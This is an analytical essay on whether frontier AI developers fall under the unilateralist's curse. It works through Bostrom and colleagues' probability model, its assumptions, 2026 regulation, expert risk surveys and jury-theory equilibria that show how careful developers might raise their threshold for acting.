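# Assumptions of the unilateralist's curse model that frontier AI development violates

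## The simple model and what it assumes

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful steps too often when any member can act alone and each relies on its own estimate of a step's value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this happens even when every member wants only what is best for everyone and no member's estimate is biased towards action. Writers on AI have since applied the idea to frontier AI companies, each of which can train or release a system that affects people far beyond its own customers.

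In one of the paper's opening cases, any one of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the earth by emitting sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation considers the matter separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the planet's average temperature drops by almost one degree. Because one nation's refusal does not stop another, the outcome depends only on the most favourable of the twenty estimates.

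The geoengineering case is hypothetical, and it may overstate how many nations could act alone. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, Harvard, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the earth's temperature. Bostrom and colleagues also give real cases. In 1859 the Australian grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting some hunting and little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether that was a mistake.

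### The developers and the step

A frontier developer is a company able to train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Because that level changes, legislators have tied the label to computing power. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), European Union law sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and California and New York set theirs at 10^26.

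Sources differ slightly on the number of developers. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the five most vocal major model developers. Six companies signed a set of safety commitments at the White House in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Together the two lists contain seven companies, all American, so a count that included China would be higher. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes only of "a sizable number of actors" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Five is a reasonable working figure, and it is the number Bostrom and his colleagues use in most of their calculations.

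"The step" is harder to identify. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system and let anyone run a copy, fits the aerosol case better than the more obvious candidate, releasing a new model to customers. Developers no longer fully controlled customer releases in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the administration's voluntary review of new frontier models did not cover American open-weight models, so a company can apparently publish its weights without outside approval.

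Other steps happen inside the company, before there is anything to release. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which a developer stops either its frontier training runs alone or those runs plus all small-scale research aimed at capabilities. A developer could also do either kind of work while its rivals abstain. Another candidate is using the present AI to build the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks this has driven a drastic acceleration since the summer of 2026 and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

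These acts differ in cost, visibility and how many companies can perform them. The simple model handles one act at a time, so anyone who claims that the curse does or does not apply to AI should say which act they mean. Some of the disagreement probably comes from people having different acts in mind. Amodei would object to the framing, since he thinks the question was always how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

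### The model

In Bostrom and colleagues' simple model, N actors each decide whether to take the step. The step has a true value, V*, its net effect on the common good, which is negative if the step is harmful. No actor knows V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d, and the errors are independent, so one actor's mistake carries no information about another's. Each actor then follows the naive rule of acting if and only if its own estimate is above zero, ignoring what it might infer from the others' restraint.

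Suppose that V* is negative. An actor goes wrong when its error is large enough to lift its estimate above zero, which happens when d is greater than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. A given actor then holds back with probability F(−V*), and wrongly proceeds with probability

p = 1 − F(−V*).

The group avoids the step only if all N actors hold back. Since the errors are independent, the N probabilities multiply to F(−V*)^N, and the chance that at least one actor proceeds is

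1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose there are five developers, the true value is −1, and errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Values are measured in units of that standard deviation, the error spread, so a true value of −1 means that the step's harm is about as large as the usual mistake in judging it. F(1) is 0.841, so each developer correctly holds back 84.1% of the time and wrongly proceeds 15.9% of the time. All five hold back with probability 0.841^5, or 42.2%. The harmful step therefore goes ahead with a probability of 57.8%, compared with 15.9% if there were only one developer.

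| Developers able to act | Chance that all hold back | Chance that at least one proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| 4 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 17.8% | 82.2% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 96.8% |

The probability is just under 50% with four agents and passes 50% with five, although Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% "for just four agents". The difference does not affect the argument.

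The last row corresponds to the aerosol case. With twenty nations and a true value of −1, someone almost always acts, and the true value has to fall to about −1.8 before the chance of that drops to even, so it matters how many nations could really do it. The same rows show that if one developer of five renounces the step whatever its own estimate, the chance that someone proceeds falls from 57.8% to 49.9%. That is a modest improvement, given that the one company makes the whole sacrifice.

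As N grows, the probability that at least one actor proceeds approaches certainty. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove this in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the 2016 article, and give the one exception. If errors have an upper limit, and the step is so bad that even the largest possible error could not make it look good, no actor proceeds, however large N is. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, but real errors might when a step's consequences are plain enough.

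### Why good steps come to little harm

Errors in the model are symmetric, so an actor is as likely to underrate a step as to overrate it. The group still takes bad steps more often than it misses good ones, because a harmful step goes ahead if even one actor wrongly judges it beneficial, while a beneficial step fails only if every actor wrongly judges it harmful.

With a true value of +1, each of the five developers has a 15.9% chance of wrongly holding back, the same as its chance of wrongly going ahead when the true value is −1. The chance that all five hold back is 0.159^5, about one in ten thousand. The working paper gives the expected result as V* × (1 − F(−V*)^N), for both harmful and beneficial steps. The formula gives the following results for one developer and for five.

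| True value | One developer: chance of the step | Five developers: chance of the step | One developer: expected result | Five developers: expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 10.9% | −0.05 | −0.22 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 57.8% | −0.16 | −0.58 |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% | −0.15 | −0.42 |
| +0.5 | 69.1% | 99.7% | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| +1 | 84.1% | 99.99% | +0.84 | +1.00 |

Having more developers helps with good steps, since five companies are less likely than one to overlook something worth doing, but this benefit is smaller than the added harm from bad steps. If half of all possible steps are worth +1 and half are worth −1, going from one developer to five gains 0.16 on average for each good step and loses 0.42 for each bad one.

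The expected loss is largest at intermediate levels of harm, because developers rarely take a very harmful step and a barely harmful one does little damage. For five developers, the loss peaks when the step's value is close to −1, where the harm is serious but still small enough for a developer to miss through an honest error. The five-developer example is therefore near the model's worst case, and its 57.8% should not be treated as typical.

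The step's value is measured in units of the error spread, so improving every developer's judgment has the same effect as making the step more obviously bad. If the five developers could halve the spread of their errors, a step at −1 would become a step at −2, and the chance that at least one proceeds would fall from 57.8% to 10.9%. If the spread doubled instead, the chance would rise to 84.2%.

### A bias of the group without biased members

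In the model, each developer's errors average zero, and a developer judging many such steps would overrate them as often as it underrated them. The group is still biased towards action, even though no developer is over-optimistic, because the highest estimate decides the outcome. With five developers, the highest estimate is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. If a step is worth −1, or one standard deviation below zero, the highest estimate is therefore slightly above zero on average.

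If the developers instead averaged the same five estimates and acted on the average, they would take the harmful step only 1.3% of the time. If they took a majority vote, they would take it 3.1% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a group's pooled judgment tends to improve as the group grows, provided its members are right more often than not and their errors are uncorrelated. Adding members makes the average estimate more accurate but the highest estimate less accurate.

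A lone developer would have to overrate the step by about 1.2 error spreads on average to match the 57.8%. Although the two problems look the same from outside, training every company's staff out of wishful thinking would correct the lone developer's problem but would not change the result for the group of five.

The unilateralist's curse is most similar to the winner's curse in auction theory. Several bidders estimate what an object is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins, but that bidder has probably overestimated its value and so overpays. The two problems have the same structure, but a bidder wants a good bargain for itself, while an actor in the 2016 model wants to do what is good for everyone.

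Bostrom and colleagues also apply the name to the reverse situation, in which any one member can block something that requires all of them. Their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the veto held by the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. The mathematics is the same with the sign changed. For example, an agreement among five developers to slow down might be worth +1 to the world but collapse if any of them stays out. If each joins only when its own estimate of the agreement's value is positive, the chance of collapse is again 57.8%. The mechanism therefore makes whatever a single company can bring about alone more likely, which does not always mean more AI. In this example, it means the failure of a good agreement.

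Some writers on AI use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a different problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to a race between two developers, in which a company that trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's becomes more willing to rush ahead the worse it believes a catastrophe would be. That may well be a real danger, but the 2016 model predicts the opposite behavior: the worse a company thinks the step is, the less likely it is to take it. The race also requires the outcome to depend on who gets there first, which the 2016 model rules out.

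### The assumptions

The argument so far has used seven assumptions, some of them only in passing. Bostrom and colleagues knew that several were too simple, and they qualified four points in the text and notes: the independence of the actors' information, the symmetry of their errors, their motives, and whether the act is irreversible.

| Assumption | What it means in the model | Did the authors qualify it? |
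|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | One actor's mistake has no bearing on another's | Yes: real actors are likely to have non-independent information |
| Equally good judgment | All errors come from one distribution, centred on zero | Yes: errors may be skewed towards optimism or caution, and actors may start from different prior beliefs |
| One value whoever acts | V* is the same whichever actor takes the step | No: they state it as an assumption and keep it |
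| One yes-or-no act | The step happens or it does not, once | In part: they discuss acts that someone can undo, but not acts that come in degrees |
| Public-spirited motives | Each actor cares only about the common good | Yes: a note deals with self-interest |
| The naive rule | Each actor proceeds if its own estimate is above zero | They treat it as the error to correct |
| No knowledge of others' estimates | Actors neither share nor infer what the others think | They propose sharing, and doubt that it always works |

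The 2013 working paper concedes in a note that other actors will probably have different prior beliefs and overlapping information, and that the number of actors may be uncertain. It says that its equations could accommodate this, but only with "a far more complex model that needs several priors", which it does not build. The note belongs to a discussion of how a rational actor should behave, but the concession also matters for the simple model. The step from F(−V*) to F(−V*)^N is valid only if the actors' errors are independent, and every figure in the table of N depends on that independence.

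Their note on skewed errors gives the model more support. If actors are typically too optimistic, even a single actor may take a very harmful step, which the authors treat as a separate problem from the curse. If actors are typically too cautious, the probability of a mistaken act still grows with their number, as long as large enough errors remain possible. In between, there may be cases where the curse usefully offsets excessive caution. The authors suspect such cases are rare but offer no evidence for this.

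"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" raises a related worry when it discusses who should have a vote, and this worry matters more for AI than was foreseeable in 2016. Some people are unable to take an action only because they judged long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. Those who can take it are then a selected group that already leans in its favour. Training a frontier model takes years of preparation and a great deal of money, and a founder who thought the result would be harmful had good reason not to start. If this selection has happened, the developers' errors do not centre on zero, which violates the model's assumption that they are unbiased.

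"The Unilateralist's Curse" discusses self-interest in a single note, which says that self-interested actors can make the wrong decision for the public either because what is good for them is bad for everyone or because they overestimate what they stand to gain. The main model deliberately leaves out both problems to show that good intentions are not enough, which a model with selfish actors could not have shown. AI companies have investors and competitors, so applying the simple model to them tests the most charitable case, in which they act only for the public good.

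Bostrom and colleagues remark only that the problem persists in a milder form when acts can be undone. They make no similar remark about acts that come in degrees, such as choosing how large a model to train or how long to test it.

The assumption of one value combines two assumptions, that the step is worth the same whoever takes it and that there is a single quantity for the actors to be wrong about. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" leaves open what the common good consists of. Its first note allows the common good to include how wellbeing is distributed, and even things that matter apart from wellbeing. But the model assumes that all the actors share the same notion of the common good. Two developers who agree on every fact about an AI model but disagree about how much risk of disaster its benefits would justify don't clearly fit this assumption, since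 neither is necessarily making an error. The paper comes close to this difficulty when it acknowledges that value in practical cases seldom takes the form of numbers that people can easily compare.

Bostrom and colleagues most want to change the last two assumptions, the naive rule and ignorance of what others think. An actor's choice settles the outcome only when no other actor has taken the step, and the others' restraint is a reason to doubt a favourable estimate. A rational actor who saw this would proceed only if its estimate exceeded a threshold set above zero. Sharing evidence beforehand could also bring the estimates closer together. Bostrom and colleagues recommend trying this first, but concede that disagreements often survive a thorough briefing and joint discussion, and that sharing the information is sometimes itself the dangerous step.

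## The case that the curse describes AI developers well

People who apply the unilateralist's curse to AI disagree about how much it explains. Some think the model fits AI developers well, while others think careful developers would escape the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that actors who care only about the outcome would not follow the naive rule. Still others think private interest matters more than error, so a company that expects to profit will go ahead whatever it believes about the common good.

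The case for a good fit does not depend on greed or carelessness. Even if every developer sincerely wants AI to benefit humanity and studies the risks before each step, the company with the most optimistic conclusion sets the level of risk for everyone. Staff who judge the risk to be higher can resign, but that does not stop the company from going ahead. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives".

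### When institutions correct the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but argued that it often matters little in practice, because institutions already correct for the curse. He doubted that a single city would start a geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world, since states have learned to settle such matters through long negotiations, where they also share information and estimates. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of drug development exist to find such dangers. Society also gains from having entrepreneurs try their ideas, even if most people are right that a particular idea is worthless.

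In these examples, one person's optimism is not enough to cause widespread harm. Other people can still stop the drug, and the entrepreneur and a few investors bear most of the losses if the company fails.

Armstrong named three kinds of case where this protection is weak. The first is tail risks, which are small chances of extreme harm that society has had little practice handling. Scientists criticised for experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, which are tools for ordinary research. Data on such risks is also scarce, so people depend on their own models and reach very different views. The second is under-regulated areas, where nobody catches the mistake. Governments in the 1920s, for example, had no effective way to control pollution from leaded petrol. The third is new technologies, which governments seldom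 regulate in advance, even though a large technology company can get a product to so many people that regulators struggle to withdraw it. Armstrong thought that future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, would be all three at once, "a simultaneous under-regulated tail risk new technology".

### Regulation in 2026

The word "under-regulated" now needs some qualification. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish their safety frameworks, which are policies that match safeguards to AI capabilities. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. The federal government has intervened case by case in who may use new models, but the review that Hess described is voluntary and doesn't cover open-weight models.

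In the model, requiring approval lowers the risk much more than requiring disclosure. Suppose that in the five-developer example a regulator must also approve the step, and that its judgment is independent of the developers' but no better than theirs. It wrongly approves 15.9% of the time, so the chance of the step falls from 57.8% to 9.2%. Under a disclosure law, one company can still take the step on its own. Disclosure can help by improving everyone's judgment, but reducing the spread of errors by a fifth would lower the chance only to 42.8%.

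Approval in one country would not settle the matter, because deferring to national laws can create a new unilateralist situation between nations, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. With two countries, each with five developers and its own regulator, the chance rises from 9.2% to 17.5%. Armstrong hoped that states would negotiate over geoengineering, but for AI, CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites one expert who thinks agreeing to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. A Lawfare analysis describes American politicians and companies citing the race with China as a reason to regulate lightly at home.

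Forecasters expect this to change slowly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks experts for predictions about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Those expecting an early restriction pointed to the EU's powers under Article 93 of its AI Act, which were due to take effect in August 2026. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but both had already been released.

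Armstrong also argued that institutions adapt to past problems, and some of the panel's forecasters similarly expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a very large one. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2035. Together, these imply roughly a 31% chance of a warning on that scale by 2035. Institutions may learn from smaller events, but frontier developers will take many steps before 2035, and these forecasts imply that they will probably take them without a warning that large. Armstrong's description therefore still seems mostly right for frontier AI, though it fits the regulation of customer releases least well.

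### More developers and more cautious ones

A theorem about large groups by Bostrom and colleagues further supports this view. However small each developer's chance of a mistake, a harmful step becomes almost certain with enough developers, because the chance that all of them avoid the mistake shrinks towards zero as their number grows. This depends on their errors being independent, which may not be true of developers with similar training and evidence.

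The theorem still applies to a group that leans pessimistic. Suppose all developers underrate every step by one standard deviation of their error. They then treat a step at −1 as unbiased developers would treat a step at −2, and each one's chance of wrongly proceeding falls from 15.9% to 2.3%. The chance that at least one proceeds is still 10.9% with five such developers and 90% with a hundred.

| Unbiased developers able to act | Chance of the step at −1 | Chance at −2 | Chance at −3 |
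|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | 2.7% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 90.0% | 12.6% |
| Developers needed for the chance to pass 50% | 5 | 31 | 514 |

The theorem is a poor guide to small groups, though. At a true value of −3, the step becomes more likely than not only with at least 514 developers, far more than anyone counts at the frontier. Having several developers can even help by offsetting their pessimism. A lone developer that underrates everything by one standard deviation of the error takes a step worth +1 only half the time, while at least one of five such developers takes it 96.9% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suspected that the curse rarely offsets caution in a useful way, but five moderately pessimistic developers would be one such case.

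The theorem makes an exception for errors with an upper limit, but in the case of AI this would protect people only if the evidence were plain enough to stop every developer from making a very low estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Errors about that chance do have a limit, because nobody can put it below zero. But a developer that puts it at zero sees only the benefits and goes ahead.

### Harm relative to the error spread

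Enormous harm alone does not make a step likely to go ahead by mistake. If the step's true value is −3, the chance that at least one of five developers takes it is under 1%. The argument that the curse describes AI developers well therefore depends on catastrophic risk being hard to estimate as well as large.

Suppose the benefits of a training run would justify at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the true chance is 10%. Estimates of small risks tend to differ by multiples, so it makes sense to measure errors as multiples. If developers are typically wrong by a factor of ten, the true risk is one error spread above the acceptable level, and at least one of the five goes ahead 57.8% of the time. If they are typically wrong by a factor of about three, the gap is two error spreads and the chance falls to 10.9%. At a factor of about two, the chance is under 1%.

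The chance of a very bad step also depends heavily on how common extreme errors are. The normal distribution makes them rare. A distribution with the same spread but more extreme errors (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) raises the chance at −3 from 0.7% to 3.4%, although it lowers the chance at −1 to 37.9%. If Armstrong is right that estimates of tail risks depend more on models than on data, occasional wild misjudgments seem likely, and the figures from the normal distribution may understate the chance of the worst steps.

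### How uncertain the experts are

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is over three times the median because a minority gave much higher figures. If answers are roughly as likely to be a given multiple above the median as the same multiple below it, they typically differ from the median by a factor of about 4.6. In the training-run example, errors of that size would lead at least one of five developers to proceed about 29% of the time. This rough conversion puts the step between −1 and −2, where the curse still matters a good deal.

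Estimates from well-known individuals differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The list probably overstates the usual spread, since people with extreme views attract attention. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, partly because they thought a few powerful voices dominated the public debate.

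Part of the spread also comes from differences in the questions. The 2026 panel defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put the chance of AI causing one at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1% and 10%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarises one result as a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. This is compatible with the panel's 1% because the events are so different, which shows that a single "risk of catastrophe" means little without a definition.

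Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a Harvard audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event, and the paper attributes the difference from the researchers' answers partly to who chose to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of selection and framing effects in expert surveys generally. Some of the disagreement in these numbers is therefore not error in estimating the same quantity, and counting all of it as error would exaggerate the curse.

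Better evidence comes from experts who answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. The questions covered AI progress in general, so the split may differ for catastrophic risk. The simple model would produce a roughly even split if experts understood their own fallibility, because independent errors would make their forecasts differ by about as much as each expert should doubt their own. However, a mixture of overconfidence and shared mistakes could produce the same split.

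None of these surveys covers the quantity in the model, the net value of one company's next step. That may be easier for a developer to judge than the fate of humanity by 2100, because it can test the system in question, or harder, because it has to weigh the benefits too. The published numbers support the claim that catastrophic AI risk is hard to estimate, but they don't establish the spread of errors for any particular training run or release.

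The heads of AI companies seem to disagree less than the experts do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a range of 10–25% for Amodei and 10–30% for Elon Musk of xAI, and both are building frontier AI anyway. The companies that go ahead are therefore not always led by people who think catastrophe is unlikely. The model can partly accommodate this, since two people who agree about the risk can still disagree about the benefits. But according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Musk has indicated that he takes part because he believes superintelligence would arrive even without him. That is a judgment about what his rivals will do, which a developer following the naive rule would not consider.

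## The case that careful developers would escape the curse

Musk's reported reason for building frontier AI is that superintelligence would arrive even without him. A careful developer would also think about its rivals, but it would draw a different conclusion. Its choice to take a step matters only if every rival holds back, since otherwise everyone gets the result anyway. It should therefore ask what it would believe about the step if it knew that every rival had decided against it.

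*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* starts from this question. It accepts the mathematics of Bostrom and colleagues but objects to how people use the result in conversation. They often treat the curse as a danger to any group of well-meaning people, even if its members don't follow the naive rule.

### Why the naive rule is not an equilibrium

The proof comes from the theory of juries. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled juries that must be unanimous to convict, so that any one juror can force an acquittal. A juror's vote matters only if all the other jurors vote to convict, which is evidence of guilt. Jurors who reason this way may convict innocent people quite often, and a larger jury may do so more often than a small one. *Rational Unilateralists* replaces the jurors with scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, any of whom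 could publish the discovery, but the proof works equally well for AI developers.

Suppose that a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each of n developers runs its own tests, which give either a favourable or an unfavourable result. Each result is right with probability p, which is above one half, and the developers' errors are independent. The developers all want the same outcome and consider taking a bad step just as harmful as missing a good one, so each wants the step to go ahead if it is more than 50% likely to be good.

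Now suppose that everyone follows the naive rule, and consider a developer whose tests were favourable. If it is decisive, its n − 1 rivals all held back, so all of them had unfavourable results. The probability of this pattern is p(1 − p)^(n−1) if the step is good and (1 − p)p^(n−1) if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the step is good is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2)).

With five developers, one has a favourable result and the other four have unfavourable ones. The favourable result cancels one of the four. If tests are right 75% of the time, each of the other three divides the odds by three, which leaves odds of 1 to 27, or a 3.6% chance that the step is good. For any group of three or more, the chance is below 50%, so the developer should hold back despite its own favourable tests. The naive rule is therefore not an equilibrium, because a developer can do better by changing only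 its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

If every developer concluded from this that it should hold back whatever its tests showed, their restraint would carry no information. A decisive developer would then have only its own favourable result to go on. That result is 75% likely to be right, so the developer should proceed. Universal restraint is an equilibrium only if developers require more confidence than one set of tests can justify, for example 90% when the tests are right 75% of the time.

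### Proceeding some of the time

Between these extremes is an equilibrium in which developers with unfavourable results hold back and those with favourable results proceed with some probability s. For a developer to be willing to leave its choice to chance, proceeding and holding back must look equally good to it. A given rival holds back with probability 1 − ps if the step is good and 1 − (1 − p)s if it is bad. The developer is indifferent when

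p(1 − ps)^(n−1) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)s)^(n−1).

If A stands for (p/(1 − p))^(1/(n−1)), the solution is

s = (A − 1) / (Ap − (1 − p)).

The essay's example has 15 actors whose signals are right 75% of the time. This makes A equal to 1.082 and s equal to 14.5%, so an actor with a favourable signal acts only about one time in seven. The same formula gives the results for other group sizes.

| Developers | Chance of proceeding after a favourable result | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that nobody takes a good step | Harmful step under the naive rule |
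|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 43.8% | 6.3% | 43.8% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 76.3% |
| 15 | 14.5% | 42.6% | 17.7% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 42.3% | 19.0% | almost 100% |
| Limit as numbers grow | 0% | 42.3% | 19.2% | 100% |

Careful developers become more reluctant as their numbers grow, so the chance that they take a harmful step settles at about 42% instead of approaching certainty. This is an improvement, but it is still a high error rate for perfectly rational people who want only what is best for everyone, and the essay calls them "still rather lousy".

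A very large group of careful developers who each decide alone does slightly worse than a single developer. If good and bad steps are equally common, one developer acting on its own tests is wrong 25% of the time, while the group is wrong about 31% of the time. If 15 developers instead compared results and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only 1.7% of the time.

In one of the game's other equilibria, a single developer acts on its own tests and the rest always hold back, which brings the error rate back to 25%. Bostrom and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, in which only the tallest person able to act may decide, but they think it is very unlikely to be widely accepted.

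The 42% also depends on how accurate the tests are and how the harm of a bad step compares with the benefit of a good one. If the tests were right 90% of the time, a large group would take a harmful step 24% of the time and miss a good one 8% of the time. If a bad step would do about 2.3 times as much harm as a good one would do good, developers should demand 70% confidence that a step is good before taking it. With tests that are right 75% of the time, a large group would then take a harmful step only 12% of the time, but it would miss 69% of the good ones. Rational developers who fear a catastrophe much more than they value the benefits might therefore never act, which is a very different failure from the curse.

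### A higher threshold

No company is likely to decide on a release by drawing lots. The randomness arises because the model allows only two test results. A company with a more finely graded estimate can instead require a higher estimate before it releases. Bostrom and colleagues proposed this in 2016, borrowing the idea from auctions. A rational bidder bids less than its own estimate of an object's value, because winning would show that its estimate was the highest. Similarly, an actor facing the curse should value the step as if its own estimate were the most favourable.

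In their example, the true values of possible steps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so are the errors in the actors' estimates. Every actor proceeds only if its estimate exceeds a common threshold. The threshold that gives the best expected result is zero for one actor, 0.54 for two and about 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five.

When all actors use the best common threshold, an actor whose estimate falls exactly on it, and who assumes that all the others' estimates fell below it, expects the step to be worth zero. No actor can then do better by switching to a different threshold while the others keep this one, so the best common threshold is also an equilibrium. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong 2012), an addendum to the original paper, covers the case of identical actors.

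| True value | Chance of the step: five developers, naive rule | Chance of the step: five developers, threshold 1.13 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| −1 | 57.8% | 8.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.2% | 23.3% |
| +0.5 | 99.7% | 78.5% |
| +1 | 99.99% | 94.9% |

The case for careful developers looks much stronger in this model. They take the harmful step at −1 only 8.0% of the time, about half the rate for a lone developer using the naive rule. Unlike in the first model, developers get a graded estimate, which shows how strong the evidence is. Five developers can require strong evidence and still take most good steps, because they have five chances of finding it. A company whose safety tests produce little more than a pass or a fail is closer to the first model, where careful reasoning helps much less.

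### What a careful developer has to know

A developer can use the threshold without seeing its rivals' estimates. But according to Bostrom and colleagues, it must know how good or bad such steps generally are, how large errors in the estimates tend to be, that these errors are independent, and that the other actors are using the same strategy. It also needs at least a rough idea of how many other actors there are.

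Some of these mistakes would make the step at −1 much more likely to go ahead. If each of the five developers wrongly believed that only two could act, they would all use a threshold of 0.54, and the chance would rise from 8.0% to 27.3%. If four used the right threshold and one followed the naive rule, the chance would be 21.3%.

If instead only one of the five developers reasons carefully, and it knows the other four follow the naive rule, it cannot lift the curse. The others' restraint is then much stronger evidence against the step, because each of them must have judged it harmful outright. The careful developer should therefore act only if its estimate is at least about 3.3, which will almost never happen. If the step's true value is −1, the chance that someone takes it is 49.9%, the same as if the careful developer had renounced it.

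A rival's inaction is evidence only if the rival could have acted and decided not to. The first company to reach a new level of capability learns nothing from the fact that nobody else has released such a model, because nobody else could have. If two rivals reach that level later and hold back, their restraint is evidence, but it can be hard to tell from outside whether a rival has decided against release or is running late.

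Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do all this. They wrote that humans only approximate ideal reasoners, so the method "might typically be infeasible". *Rational Unilateralists* replies that the proof does not depend on identical prior beliefs, particularly if people's private evidence is accurate, and it points to experiments and auctions as signs that people do reason this way.

### Evidence from juries

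Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in the laboratory. They put people in groups of three or six to reach a jury-like verdict, varied whether conviction needed a majority or a unanimous vote, and let some groups take a straw poll first. Under the unanimity rule, a single vote to acquit decides the case, so voting to acquit is the unilateral act. With five jurors whose evidence is right 75% of the time, the theory predicts that a juror with evidence of innocence will vote to acquit only 43% of the time. Participants did sometimes vote against their own evidence, much as the theory predicts.

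The verdicts fitted Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory less well. It predicts that juries will convict more innocent people under unanimity than under majority rule, but the laboratory juries convicted fewer. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote is enough to acquit, so occasional mistakes by individuals have a large effect on the verdict.

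Occasional mistakes weaken the case that careful developers would escape the curse, because a group can take harmful steps fairly often even if each developer is careful nearly all the time. Suppose the five developers use the threshold of 1.13, but each also goes ahead by mistake 5% of the time, perhaps because a manager overrules the safety team or someone misreads a test. The chance that at least one of them takes a step with a value of −1 then rises from 8.0% to 28.8%.

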